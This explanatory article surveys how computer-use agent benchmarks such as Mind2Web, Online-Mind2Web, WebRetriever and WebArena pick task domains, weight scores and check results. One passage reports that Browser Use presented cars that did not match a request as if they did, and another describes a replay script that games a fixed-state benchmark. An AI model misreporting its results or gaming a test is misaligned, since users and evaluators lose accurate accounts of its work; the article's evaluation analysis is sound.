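# How benchmarks for computer-use agents choose their task domains, and what the choice covers

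## What a computer-use benchmark is and what its task domains are

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software through its interface. It receives an image of the screen and responds by clicking, typing or running commands. An agent that works only inside a browser is called a web agent. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. The choice of tasks determines which parts of life and work the score covers.

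The choice of task domains matters more now that scores are high. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a project to measure the speed of computer-use agents, lists four models that complete between 78.7% and 86.1% of a well-known set of desktop tasks, above the human reference score of 72.4%. How well these scores predict whether the agents could also handle a benefits application or a museum's ticket desk depends on how closely the tasks resemble that work.

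### One task, from instruction to last click

Suppose a user types this instruction to a computer-use agent: "Buy two tickets for Friday's concert at the town hall, the cheapest you can find, and pay with my saved card." The agent is a language model running in a loop. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al., 2026) describes the loop in standard notation. At time t, the computer is in state sₜ, which includes every running program. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, often a screenshot, and uses it and the instruction i to pick an action aₜ.

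The menu of actions is short. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal computer use, the agent gets a screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels and a list of its earlier actions. It can click, type, press a key, scroll, drag, wait, ask for another screenshot, or declare the task done or failed. (The agents there also have a command line.)

In the concert task, the first screenshot shows the front page of a ticket shop. The agent returns a click at the coordinates of the search box. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. The agent types the name of the hall, presses Enter, scrolls down and clicks on Friday. The seating plan loads slowly, so the agent waits. Then it sorts the seats by price, sets the quantity to two, opens the basket, selects the saved card and clicks "Pay". A confirmation page appears, and the agent reports that the task is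 done.

The task takes about a dozen actions, and the agent can get most of them wrong. It might click Saturday or leave a box for ticket insurance ticked, and it would still report the task as done.

### The parts of a benchmark

To turn this errand into a test, a designer has to specify everything the user left open. The *instruction* is the sentence the agent receives. The *starting state* covers which page is open, whether the user is logged in and what is already in the basket. The *environment* is the software where the task happens, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). *OS-MAP* (2025), a desktop benchmark, keeps each task's setup, instruction and checking rules in one file and restores a saved copy of the virtual machine before every run.

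When a benchmark restores exactly the same state before each run, a script can pass tasks by replaying recorded actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's successful runs and wrote a small script that repeated the same clicks without checking the screen. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On the team's own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual style and the opening screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

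A *step limit* stops agents that would otherwise continue indefinitely. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes the OSWorld loop as ending when the agent declares success or failure or reaches the maximum number of steps. Limits also reduce the cost of a run, which can be large. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of long tasks at about $4,000.

The *checker* is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. For the concert, it might look for a new order in the shop's database, compare the final web address with an expected one, or read the agent's closing message. Any of these methods can give the wrong verdict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the checker had rejected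 a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. They looked only at failures, so the audit gives no estimate of undeserved passes. Checks on the records of a workplace system produced no detected mistakes in 24 cases, while 5 of 23 failures on open-web questions came from broken tasks. A gap between an agent's scores in two domains may therefore partly reflect differences between their checkers.

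Finally, a benchmark has a *headline score*, the average over all tasks, which is the figure people usually quote. It commonly either gives partial credit or uses binary completion, which counts only tasks with every requirement met. Suppose the concert task has five requirements (the right concert, the right day, two seats, the lowest price, the saved card) and the agent gets only the day wrong. It scores 4/5, or 0.8, with partial credit and 0 under binary completion. Sager and colleagues recommend binary completion as the main measure because one wrong action can have serious consequences. Aggarwal and colleagues report the average with partial credit. A score of 0.8 overstates how useful tickets for the wrong night are to the user, but it may help a developer who is trying to improve the agent see how close it came.

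### Where a task domain comes from

A task domain is the area of life or work, such as entertainment, finance or public policy, to which a designer assigns a task. Some researchers use the word differently. In the survey by Sager and colleagues, the domains are platforms (the web, Android phones and personal computers), and tasks from any area of life can run on each of them.

A task's domain depends on how the benchmark's designer sorts tasks. If the designer sorts by website category, buying a concert ticket falls under entertainment. Sorted by program, it falls under "web browser", along with hotel bookings and tax returns. Sorted by subject matter, it falls under music, along with questions about streaming figures. Sorted by occupation, it could fall under concierges, whose profile on O\*NET OnLine, a US government careers site, includes obtaining "tickets to special events" among their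 tasks.

Designers can also sort tasks by the kind of activity. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such domains, including consumer transactions and information retrieval. Looking up the concert and buying the ticket would fall into different domains, although the user does both in one sitting.

Two benchmarks can each report a score for "entertainment" and share almost no tasks. A benchmark can also look broad under one classification scheme and narrow under another, for example if its tasks cover ten categories of website but all involve looking up a price.

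### O\*NET and the SOC

Sorting by occupation has the advantage of using an existing list that nobody drew up with AI agents in mind. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the US government's list of occupations, arranges 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The first two digits of each six-digit code give the group. O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor, describes what people in each occupation do. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. It groups more than 19,000 task statements, through two intermediate levels, into 41 general activities, such as getting information.

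A concierge's SOC code is 39-6012, so a concierge buying a ticket falls under group 39, personal care and service. Group 27, which includes entertainment, covers the performers. The SOC is limited to work for pay or profit, so it leaves out people buying tickets for themselves. The lists also change. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) records updates to 218 occupations in the August 2026 release, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the current SOC review to finish by the beginning of 2027, for use from 2028.

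### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated list that a benchmark's tasks include, so a coverage figure means little without knowing the list. Coverage of domains measures how many areas of life or work appear in the tasks, while coverage of skills measures how many kinds of mental or practical operation the tasks require. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines domains as the contexts specific to a job and skills as processes that carry over between jobs. For example, a concierge checking concert times and a clerk checking an insurance policy are both getting information, but in different domains. A benchmark made entirely of look-up questions could therefore include every domain on the list and still test very little besides looking things up.

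Coverage can also mean the share of a single site's or program's functions that the tasks use. The ticket shop has a search page and a checkout, but also refunds, gift cards, seat upgrades and a waiting list. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts line coverage, a software-testing measure of the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It maps a website by following its links, treats the first-level pages as a rough list of the site's functions, and counts how many of those pages the tasks use. Three earlier task sets covered 20.2%, 24.3% and 11.0% of these pages, while *GTA*'s automatically generated tasks covered 77.4% to 80.7%. *GTA* measured each earlier set on only one website, different for each set, so the figures can't be used to rank the three, but they suggest that tasks can leave most of a site unused.

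The new tasks cover more functions, but people rated them less realistic than those of AgentTrek, one of the earlier sets. In samples of 20 tasks from each set, the new tasks averaged 1.53 for realism on a scale from 1 to 3, and AgentTrek's averaged 1.98. Most visitors may have no reason to use many of the pages that the new tasks cover. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, instead identifies each app's key functions from what real users had asked mobile assistants to do. It lists 13 for the video app bilibili. This method excludes pages nobody needs, but probably also functions that people have not yet thought of giving to an assistant.

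### Realism, reproducibility and the cost of another domain

The domains a benchmark can include depend heavily on where its tasks run. A live website is a real public site, and its owner can change it or block agents at any time. A self-hosted copy is a site rebuilt or installed on the tester's own machines, where it can be reset before each run. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) adds two more settings, remotely hosted workplace systems and offline recordings. Recordings are safe and easy to reuse, but scoring against them penalises an agent for taking any route that the recorded person did not take. Sager and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when testers ran it online instead of offline.

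Live sites offer realistic conditions that nobody has to build. A real ticket shop already has a cookie banner, a queue and sold-out Fridays, and adding another domain can start with adding another address. But a task to buy tickets for a particular Friday can't be used after that date, and a tester can't sensibly buy real tickets every time an agent runs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that constant change makes automatic checking hard, and *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, interfere with testing and will probably get stricter. *ScaleCUA* (2025) gave up on live sites partly because most of the sites in these benchmarks are in the United States, and researchers in China could not reach them reliably.

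Copies of websites make tests reproducible, because an agent tested again next year, or by somebody else, meets the same conditions. It can buy the tickets a thousand times. But somebody has to build the ticket shop, fill it with concerts and customers, and write the checks for whether the agent succeeded, then repeat the work for a library or a tax office, so self-hosted benchmarks tend to have few sites. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a similar problem with desktop tests, which need so much computing to set up that they are slow and expensive.

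Yuan and colleagues call this problem a trilemma between realism, reproducibility and scale. They also consider the existing copies of websites too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) is more favorable, citing the self-hosted benchmark WebArena as proof that a test can be both realistic and reproducible. Much of this disagreement seems to be about what the benchmark is for. A benchmark can rank two agents without cookie banners if the banners would hinder both equally, but it needs them to estimate how often an agent will succeed in real shops.

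*WebForge* addresses this by having AI models build the websites, including pop-ups. The models produced 1,260 tasks in seven domains, and 934 of them passed an automatic check that the task could be solved. This approach makes another domain easy to add, but a ticket shop generated by a language model may differ from a real one.

### The headline score as a weighted average

Cost also affects the score through the number of tasks in each domain. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks in k domains, with n₁ tasks in the first domain, n₂ in the second and so on, and an agent's average scores in those domains are s₁, s₂ and so on. The headline score is

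S = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₖsₖ) / N

which is a weighted average in which each domain's weight is its share of the tasks, n/N. Take an invented benchmark with 100 tasks and two invented agents.

| Domain | Tasks | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 70 | 0.70 | 90% | 70% |
| Office work | 20 | 0.20 | 60% | 80% |
| Public policy | 10 | 0.10 | 20% | 80% |
| **Headline score** | 100 | 1.00 | **77%** | **73%** |
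| Domains weighted equally | | | 57% | 77% |

Agent A wins on the headline score because 70 of the tasks are shopping. If it doubled its public policy score from 20% to 40%, its headline score would rise by two points, about as much as if it raised its shopping score from 90% to 93%. A developer who looks only at the headline score therefore has little reason to work on public policy tasks.

Real results show the same effect. In *WebForge*, GPT-5-Mini scored 60.4% overall and GPT-5.2 scored 59.5%, although GPT-5.2 scored higher in four of the seven domains. GPT-5-Mini's nine-point lead in information retrieval offset much of its deficit in those four.

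D'Oro and colleagues propose averaging within each app first and then across apps, so that every app counts equally however many tasks it has. Averaging by domain in the same way gives the last row of the table, where agent B wins easily. But ten policy tasks now count as much as seventy shopping tasks, and a success rate based on ten tasks is imprecise. If agent A completed two of the ten, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, would run from about 6% to 51%. That interval is too narrow if the ten tasks resemble one another.

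Weighting domains equally is also a choice, because it treats public policy and shopping as equally important to whoever reads the score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* weights parts of the labour market by employment and pay. This suits a question about jobs, but it would give no weight to personal tasks such as buying oneself a concert ticket.

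## Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web: choosing popular live websites by category

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) chose the websites for *Mind2Web* by sorting sites into everyday categories and taking popular ones from each. They collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Several later benchmarks reuse these tasks, and at least one copies the method on a larger scale.

### From five categories to 137 websites

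The Ohio State University team started with five top-level categories: travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information. They divided these into 31 subdomains and ranked the websites in each by popularity in the United States, using figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. They then picked three to five representative sites per subdomain by hand.

The list of 31 subdomains determined how many sites each area of life got, while the traffic ranking helped determine which sites represented each subdomain. If video streaming and museums were both subdomains, each would get three to five sites, even if streaming had a thousand times as many visitors. Deng and colleagues give no rule for drawing up the list, such as basing it on a survey of what people do online.

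The five categories do not include government. The website of a tax office or motor vehicle department fits most easily under service or information, so a score for either category would not show how well an agent handles government sites.

The team also selected only sites that worked with its recording software and posed no access problems. It acknowledges that the resulting set is mostly English-language sites used in the United States. It suggests adding other countries and languages later, along with tasks from professionals in fields such as law and research.

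### How paid workers wrote the tasks

The tasks came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A worker chose one of the websites, read ten sample tasks that ChatGPT had generated for it, and proposed up to five new ones. One sample for the American Airlines site was to book a round trip from New York to London for under $800. Each proposed task had to describe a goal rather than a list of steps, and had to take several interactions to complete. The researchers rejected proposals that were too close to the samples.

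This procedure records what workers could imagine doing on a site, with some prompting from a language model, which may differ from what the site's visitors do. Workers earned five cents for a set of proposals and 80 cents for each accepted task they then demonstrated, which may have favored tasks that were quick to think of and finish.

Once a site had about 20 tasks, the team stopped offering it to workers, so the tasks are spread fairly evenly, averaging 17 per site. A domain's weight in the overall score depends mainly on how many sites it has, and hardly at all on how many people use them.

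Workers demonstrated each task in a browser while software saved the pages and recorded the actions. To avoid booking real appointments or posting real comments, workers used a fake click, which the software recorded without carrying out. The researchers checked 2,411 demonstrations, discarded 61 and edited the descriptions of another 390. The average task takes 7.3 actions.

### The test on unfamiliar domains

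Deng and colleagues also used the categories to test whether an agent trained in some of them could work in others. They trained models on 1,009 tasks from travel, shopping and entertainment. They first tested the models on 252 new tasks from those categories, without holding out any websites, and then on 177 tasks from websites that were not in the training data. The last test used 912 tasks from information and service, two categories they had kept out of training.

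At each step, the models received a saved copy of the current page and the correct earlier actions, and had to choose the next action. The best model got 52.0% of the steps right in the first set, 38.9% on the unfamiliar websites and 39.6% in the unfamiliar categories, so an unfamiliar category lowered the score no more than an unfamiliar website did. The paper concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how websites look and work, and much less from their subject matter.

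If that were true in general, a benchmark designer could worry less about domains and collect many different websites instead. But the evidence comes only from popular sites, which tend to share the same search boxes, calendars and filters. A model can also choose the right button on a tax form without understanding the form well enough to fill it in. Completing whole tasks would be a better test of that understanding, but the best model completed only 5.2%, 5.1% and 2.9% of them in the three sets. The 5.1% is nine tasks out of 177, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

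The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Current agents run on general models trained on so much web text that it would be hard to find a category of popular website unfamiliar to them.

### The case against WebVoyager

By 2025 many developers were testing agents on live websites instead of saved pages, usually with WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as having 643 tasks on 15 websites. OpenAI's agent Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use both scored close to 90% on it, according to their developers. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (June 2025) reported 92.2%.

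Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), including two of the researchers behind Mind2Web, argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that such scores greatly exaggerated what agents could do. They considered WebVoyager's 15 websites far too few and most of its tasks too simple. WebVoyager's designers had started from modified Mind2Web tasks and had a language model generate more.

To measure how easy WebVoyager's tasks were, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, clicked a result and looked for the answer there. It never used the website's own menus or search box. The agent completed 51 of a sample of 100 tasks.

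Xue and colleagues also distrusted WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that reads the agent's closing message along with its screenshots, because agents' closing messages are often wrong. In one test, a user asked Browser Use for Nissans and Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and it presented a list that included cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request. When they tried this judging method on their own tasks, using GPT-4o, it agreed with human reviewers on 73.9% of runs.

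Browser Use scored 30.0% on their new benchmark, with people as judges. The drop of about 60 points combines the effects of harder tasks, nine times as many websites, stricter judging and a ban on using Google. The drop supports the claim that the old scores were inflated, but it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from the choice of websites.

### Assembling 300 tasks on 136 sites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue and colleagues first drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web and checked whether they still worked. They kept 167 of the original tasks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rewrote 24 more. They took 34 from Mind2Web-Live, an earlier attempt to run the tasks on live sites, and wrote 75 new ones for websites with high traffic. They removed ambiguous tasks and websites with strong protection against bots.

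Three quarters of the tasks therefore derive from the 2023 collection and keep its categories. The paper describes the domains only loosely, as "clothing, food, housing, finance, entertainment, and transportation". Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* page, on an independent leaderboard site, adds government to the list.

The new entertainment tasks are varied. On the film site IMDb, the agent has to find a film in the top 250 that is available on the streaming service AMC+. On SoundCloud, it has to find the top song in the rock chart and open the page of a user who reposted it. Other tasks are to solve a chess puzzle on chess.com and to use Imgur to make a meme with a frog in the background.

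The chess puzzle and the meme are unusual among the 20 sample tasks that Xue and colleagues print. The other 18 involve finding, comparing or calculating something, such as the cost of sending a three-pound parcel. None involves paying for anything or sending a message to anyone, as one would expect of a test on live websites. One sample task, estimating the federal income tax on $158,500, does concern public administration, but the agent uses SmartAsset, a commercial website.

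### What two tasks per site can show

Online-Mind2Web spreads its tasks very thinly compared with WebVoyager.

| Benchmark | Websites | Tasks | Tasks per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 137 | 2,350 | 17.2 |
| WebVoyager | 15 | 643 | 42.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 | 300 | 2.2 |
| WebRetriever | 800 | 1,550 | 1.9 |

Two tasks are too few to show how well an agent handles a particular website. If an agent completes both, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 34% to 100%. Two tasks also leave most of a site's functions untested.

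The thin spread is much better for estimating how an agent would do on popular websites in general. Tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together, because an agent that can't operate the site's calendar will fail every task that needs a date. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering:

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number per site, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes on the same site are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation chosen only for illustration, Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks are equivalent to about 268 independent ones, and WebVoyager's 643 to about 124. A stronger correlation would reduce WebVoyager's figure by a larger proportion than Online-Mind2Web's.

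With 268 effective tasks, an overall score of 61% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Scores for single domains are much less certain. If the 300 tasks were spread evenly over the original 31 subdomains, each would have about ten, as many as the public policy tasks in the previous section's invented benchmark. The benchmark can therefore support a claim about popular websites that allow agents, but it has too few tasks to support much of a claim about music or government sites alone.

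### How people and WebJudge decide

Human reviewers provide the reference scores for Online-Mind2Web. In the original study, at least two people examined the actions and screenshots from each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the headline score, each run counts as either a success or a failure.

Because human review is slow, Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. A language model first lists the requirements in the instruction. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, the model produces a verdict from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge never uses the agent's closing message. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 85.7% of runs.

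WebJudge's instructions are strict about search filters. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent sets the limit at $25, the run fails, even though every item shown is cheap enough. A run can also succeed with no results if the agent has set everything correctly. The tasks also depend heavily on filters. When Xue and colleagues analyzed Operator's failures, 57.7% were errors in filtering or sorting. In one case, the user wanted used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, and Operator selected 2001 to 2012. Much of the benchmark therefore tests one skill, narrowing down a list, across many subjects.

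### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the 2025 tests, Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, so other developers seemed to have made surprisingly little progress in a year. Agents did much worse on longer tasks. Claude completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but average scores across the six agents fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

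Since then, the best agents have come close to the maximum score. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists scores from human evaluation, including 69.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 78.7% for a November 2025 version of Yutori's agent, Navigator. A later version of Navigator scored 97.3%, and another agent, Hark Handoff, scored 97.67%, failing seven of the 300 tasks. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* still ranked Hark first in its August 5, 2026 update. Blink's developers report a perfect score for their agent.

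WebJudge is too imprecise to rank the leading agents. Its verdicts differ from those of human reviewers on about one run in seven, while the leading agents fail about one in forty. It can also score an agent much lower than people do. Steel lists the November 2025 Navigator at 64.7% by WebJudge, 14 points below its human score. Careerflow, which carries out the human reviews, charges $3,500 for a full set of 300 runs.

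The tasks are public, which is another reason for some caution about scores near 100%. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State, which helps maintain the leaderboard, tells developers to start each task on the named website and not to train agents on the tasks, but it relies largely on developers to follow the second rule. Even so, 97% on live websites is a remarkable result for a benchmark designed to be hard, and it leaves little room to measure further progress.

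### WebRetriever's 800 websites

*WebRetriever* applies the same basic method to a much longer list. It has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, in eight sectors:

- technology and internet
- business and finance
- education and research
- culture, entertainment and travel
- life services
- healthcare
- industrial manufacturing
- public services

The designers took the top 30 websites in each sector by Similarweb traffic, which accounts for at most 240 of the 800 websites, or 30%. They added specialized sites from directories kept by internet research organizations, such as the Chinese site 199it, so most of the remaining sites depend on what the directories' editors considered worth including. The websites come from China, the United States, Europe, Africa and Latin America, among other places.

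Dong, Fu and colleagues used a team of 14 rather than crowd workers to write the tasks. The team included industry experts, managers, data analysts and university students, who wrote tasks for websites in fields they knew. Reviewers corrected 54% of the tasks at least once, which suggests that clear, workable tasks are hard to write even for people who know the subject.

The eight sectors include public services, which covers government websites. One sample task, on the website of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is to find out whether the department provides guide dogs for blind veterans. Another is to find brain health charts on the National Institutes of Health site. Members of the public might want this information, but both tasks are look-ups, and neither requires the agent to apply for a benefit or fill in an official form. Entertainment shares a sector with culture and travel,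 so a score for that sector would mix film listings with hiking routes.

Three of the agents tested on *WebRetriever* had also been tested on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, with the same version of GPT-4o. The table gives their human-evaluated scores. The *WebRetriever* scores are from the basic test, in which the agent only has to reach the right page.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | WebRetriever |
|---|---|---|
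| SeeAct | 30.7% | 9.2% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 11.6% |

All three did worse on the longer list, and their order changed. SeeAct was slightly ahead on Online-Mind2Web but came last on *WebRetriever*, where Browser Use scored more than twice as high as SeeAct. Specialized sites and languages other than English may explain part of this, but the tasks are also different and the websites had more time to change. The best agent tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its computer-use mode, reached 37.1%. All the agents tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures don't show how the best current agents would do.

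A separate set of 100 tasks requires agents to extract an answer as well as reach the page. Gemini scored 21% on these tasks, and 43% when it only had to reach the page. Mind2Web chose popular websites, but for these tasks the designers generally avoided very popular ones, because search engines already summarize their contents. They favored less exposed sources such as government portals, regulators' databases and academic archives. Popular websites are a reasonable sample of what people use, but an agent can often answer questions about them without really using the sites, as the simple Google agent showed on WebVoyager.

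### How live tasks decay

When Xue and colleagues checked their 650 tasks from Mind2Web, about two years after its release, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution. Some of those tasks were still possible, since a redesigned menu can make a recording obsolete without making the task impossible. If tasks kept going out of date at the same rate, only about 28% would still be up to date after four years without repairs.

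Websites can also block agents. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this when they built *PersonaCUABench*, which uses existing tasks to test how agents respond when different kinds of people make the same request. Their live tasks came from *Odysseys*, a 2026 benchmark of 200 long tasks in which agents gather and compare information across live websites. The rest came from a benchmark that uses replicas of well-known sites.

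The team kept 74 tasks and dropped 20, 12 of them because a live website had blocked automated access or failed to load. The others included two duplicates and a task that required watching a video. The team kept 38 live tasks, so it must have considered between 50 and 55, and access problems removed more than a fifth of those within the year *Odysseys* came out. The team also lost three tasks on a replica site because it could not reach the server hosting it.

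A website may block one team's browser but not another's, so two teams running the same live benchmark may end up with different tasks. Blocking probably also affects some domains more than others. Ticket sellers, for example, have a strong reason to block programs because touts use them to buy seats in bulk. Mind2Web, Online-Mind2Web and PersonaCUABench all left out sites that caused access problems. Their scores therefore measure performance only on sites that let agents in, and an agent that scores 97% may still be unable to access a ticket seller's site.

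Designers can keep tasks valid for longer by using only questions whose answers do not change over time, as AssistantBench, another live benchmark, does. As Xue and colleagues point out, this excludes anything that requires up-to-date information, such as today's ticket prices, and any task that consists of doing something instead of answering a question, such as putting two tickets in the basket.

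Online-Mind2Web and *WebRetriever* instead promise to replace tasks that stop working. Both match the new task to the old one by difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. This keeps later versions roughly as hard as earlier ones, although agents tested a year apart may not face exactly the same 300 or 1,550 tasks. Neither requires the new task to come from the same domain, so a question about veterans' benefits could be replaced by a search for running shoes that takes the same number of steps. After enough replacements, the benchmark could cover a different mix of domains.

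## WebArena: a few kinds of website copied onto the tester's own servers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept the tasks in *WebArena* from decaying by running websites on their own machines instead of using live ones. The Carnegie Mellon University team set up a handful of sites, filled them mostly with real data and wrote 812 tasks for them. Agents can buy, post and delete things there as often as the tester likes. Because there are so few sites, what the benchmark covers depends heavily on how the team chose them.

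### Twelve browser histories

WebArena's twelve authors went through their own browser histories and summarized what they had been trying to do in particular stretches of browsing, which produced about 200 examples. They sorted the sites in these examples into categories and built one site for each of the four most prominent: online shopping, forums, collaborative software development, and content management, such as running an online shop. They also added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and reference works, because people often need such tools partway through a task.

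Mind2Web's designers had started from a list of categories and looked for popular sites to fill them. Browser histories are better evidence of what people do online, but WebArena's came from a single research team. Its four categories leave out email and video, which the team presumably used, so the choice must have involved some judgment as well as counting.

### The software and its contents

For most of the sites, the team used open-source software and imported samples of real data.

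| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | About 90,000 products |
| Forum | Postmill, similar to Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts |
| Software development | GitLab | 300 projects, over 1,000 contributors' accounts |
| Shop administration | Magento's staff pages | Magento's own sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

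The agent is already logged in as a user with a history of activity. On the shopping site, for instance, the user has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so the agent can be asked when the user last bought shampoo.

Each site runs in a Docker container, a package containing a program and its data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The tester decides when to reset, and Zhou and colleagues considered it unnecessary after tasks that only involve looking something up. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a successor to the benchmark, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues object that WebArena keeps its state from one task to the next. If an agent wrongly deletes a product review, a later task that involves counting reviews may have a different answer.

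### One task from instruction to check

One WebArena task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the New York forum, open the form for new posts, write the question and submit it. The checker then finds the address of the new post and reads the text on that page. The agent passes only if the address contains "/f/nyc", which confirms that the post is in the right forum, and the text contains "a car in NYC".

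The agent can reach this result by any route, whereas the original Mind2Web test compared each click with a recorded one. But the test of the post's wording is so crude that "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass and "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail.

For questions, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the two must be identical, the agent's answer must contain certain words, or GPT-4 must judge that the two mean the same thing. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent passes by saying so. When the researchers told a GPT-4 agent to stop if a task was impossible, it wrongly stopped on 54.9% of the possible tasks.

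### The objection from computer science

Four of WebArena's authors, including Zhou and Xu, later co-wrote a paper criticizing this way of choosing tasks. In *The Agent Company*, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that picking tasks from a research team's own activity relies on rules of thumb and ignores how important or time-consuming the tasks are. They say this favors what matters to computer science academics over what the whole population does. They used data on occupations instead.

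The objection seems right. Most people have never used GitLab or the staff pages of an online shop, which are two of the four main sites. Zhou and colleagues say that an average user may not know the term "merge request", which means a proposal to add changes to a shared program. They also deliberately added forums about machine learning. The human reference score, 78.2%, comes from five computer science graduate students.

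### What the copies made possible

WebArena's choice of domains is biased, but an agent can do much more within those domains than on a live site. It can safely place an order, and a program can check the shop's records to see whether the order exists.

Copied sites also keep the correct answers from changing. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of 532 tasks more tedious than WebArena's, uses the same copied sites for this reason. Its tasks involve collecting large amounts of information, and on a live shop the products and review counts change too often for a stored answer to stay correct.

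The tasks have lasted well. *Web$hell* (2026) used a corrected version of the benchmark and had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks, or 2.8%, because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded. By comparison, nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues checked were out of date after about two years.

### What a copy leaves out

WebArena's method requires software that anyone can install and data that a team can obtain. Both are available for shops and software projects, but they are much harder to get for streaming services, banks and government accounts.

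A team can imitate the screens of such services. *WebArena-Pro* has 20 self-hosted applications, including counterparts of Spotify, YouTube and the budgeting service Mint. Kerboua and colleagues say that each one reproduces a pattern of use without matching the original's data or features. An imitation of Spotify has neither its licensed catalog nor recommendations based on millions of listeners. An imitation bank can show a balance and a transfer form, but it can't move money to a real bank or run the bank's real identity checks. An imitation tax office would have similar limits, because the useful pages of a real one are mostly behind a login and contain private records. An agent could practice filling in the forms, but its score would be weak evidence of whether it could complete the whole process.

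Copies of simpler sites also leave out parts of the originals. WebArena's map covers only part of one country because the full data would take up too much space. The copied shop has no paid placements at the top of its search results, its layout stays the same until somebody installs a new version, and nobody needs to keep bots out. An agent that works for real users will encounter CAPTCHAs, though Zhou and colleagues count their absence from WebArena as an advantage.

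*WAREX* (Kara et al., 2025) describes a tool that restores some of the problems missing from the copied sites by sitting between the agent and the site and simulating common website failures. With these failures added, success rates fell significantly on WebArena and two other benchmarks.

A small, unchanging set of sites also lets developers prepare for the test. Several high-scoring agents came with written hints about where to find things on each site. In *ActionEngine* (2026), the agent carried out a practice task for each of WebArena's task templates before the test, so that it could correct its model of the sites. Such preparation is sensible for an agent that will work with software a company uses every day, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar websites.

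After the previous section's correction for clustered tasks, with the same illustrative correlation of 0.1, WebArena's 812 tasks on six sites are equivalent to about 56 independent tasks, while Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks are equivalent to about 268.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best agent in the original study, based on GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the tasks. By January 2026, *ColorBrowserAgent* had reached 71.2% overall, with 87.4% on the forum and 55.9% on the map. In May, *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reported 75.7%. It also compared agents on the 179 tasks that the graduate students had attempted.

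| Agent | Hints about the sites | All 812 tasks | The 179 human-tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | Yes | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| OpenAI Operator | Yes | 58.1% | not reported |
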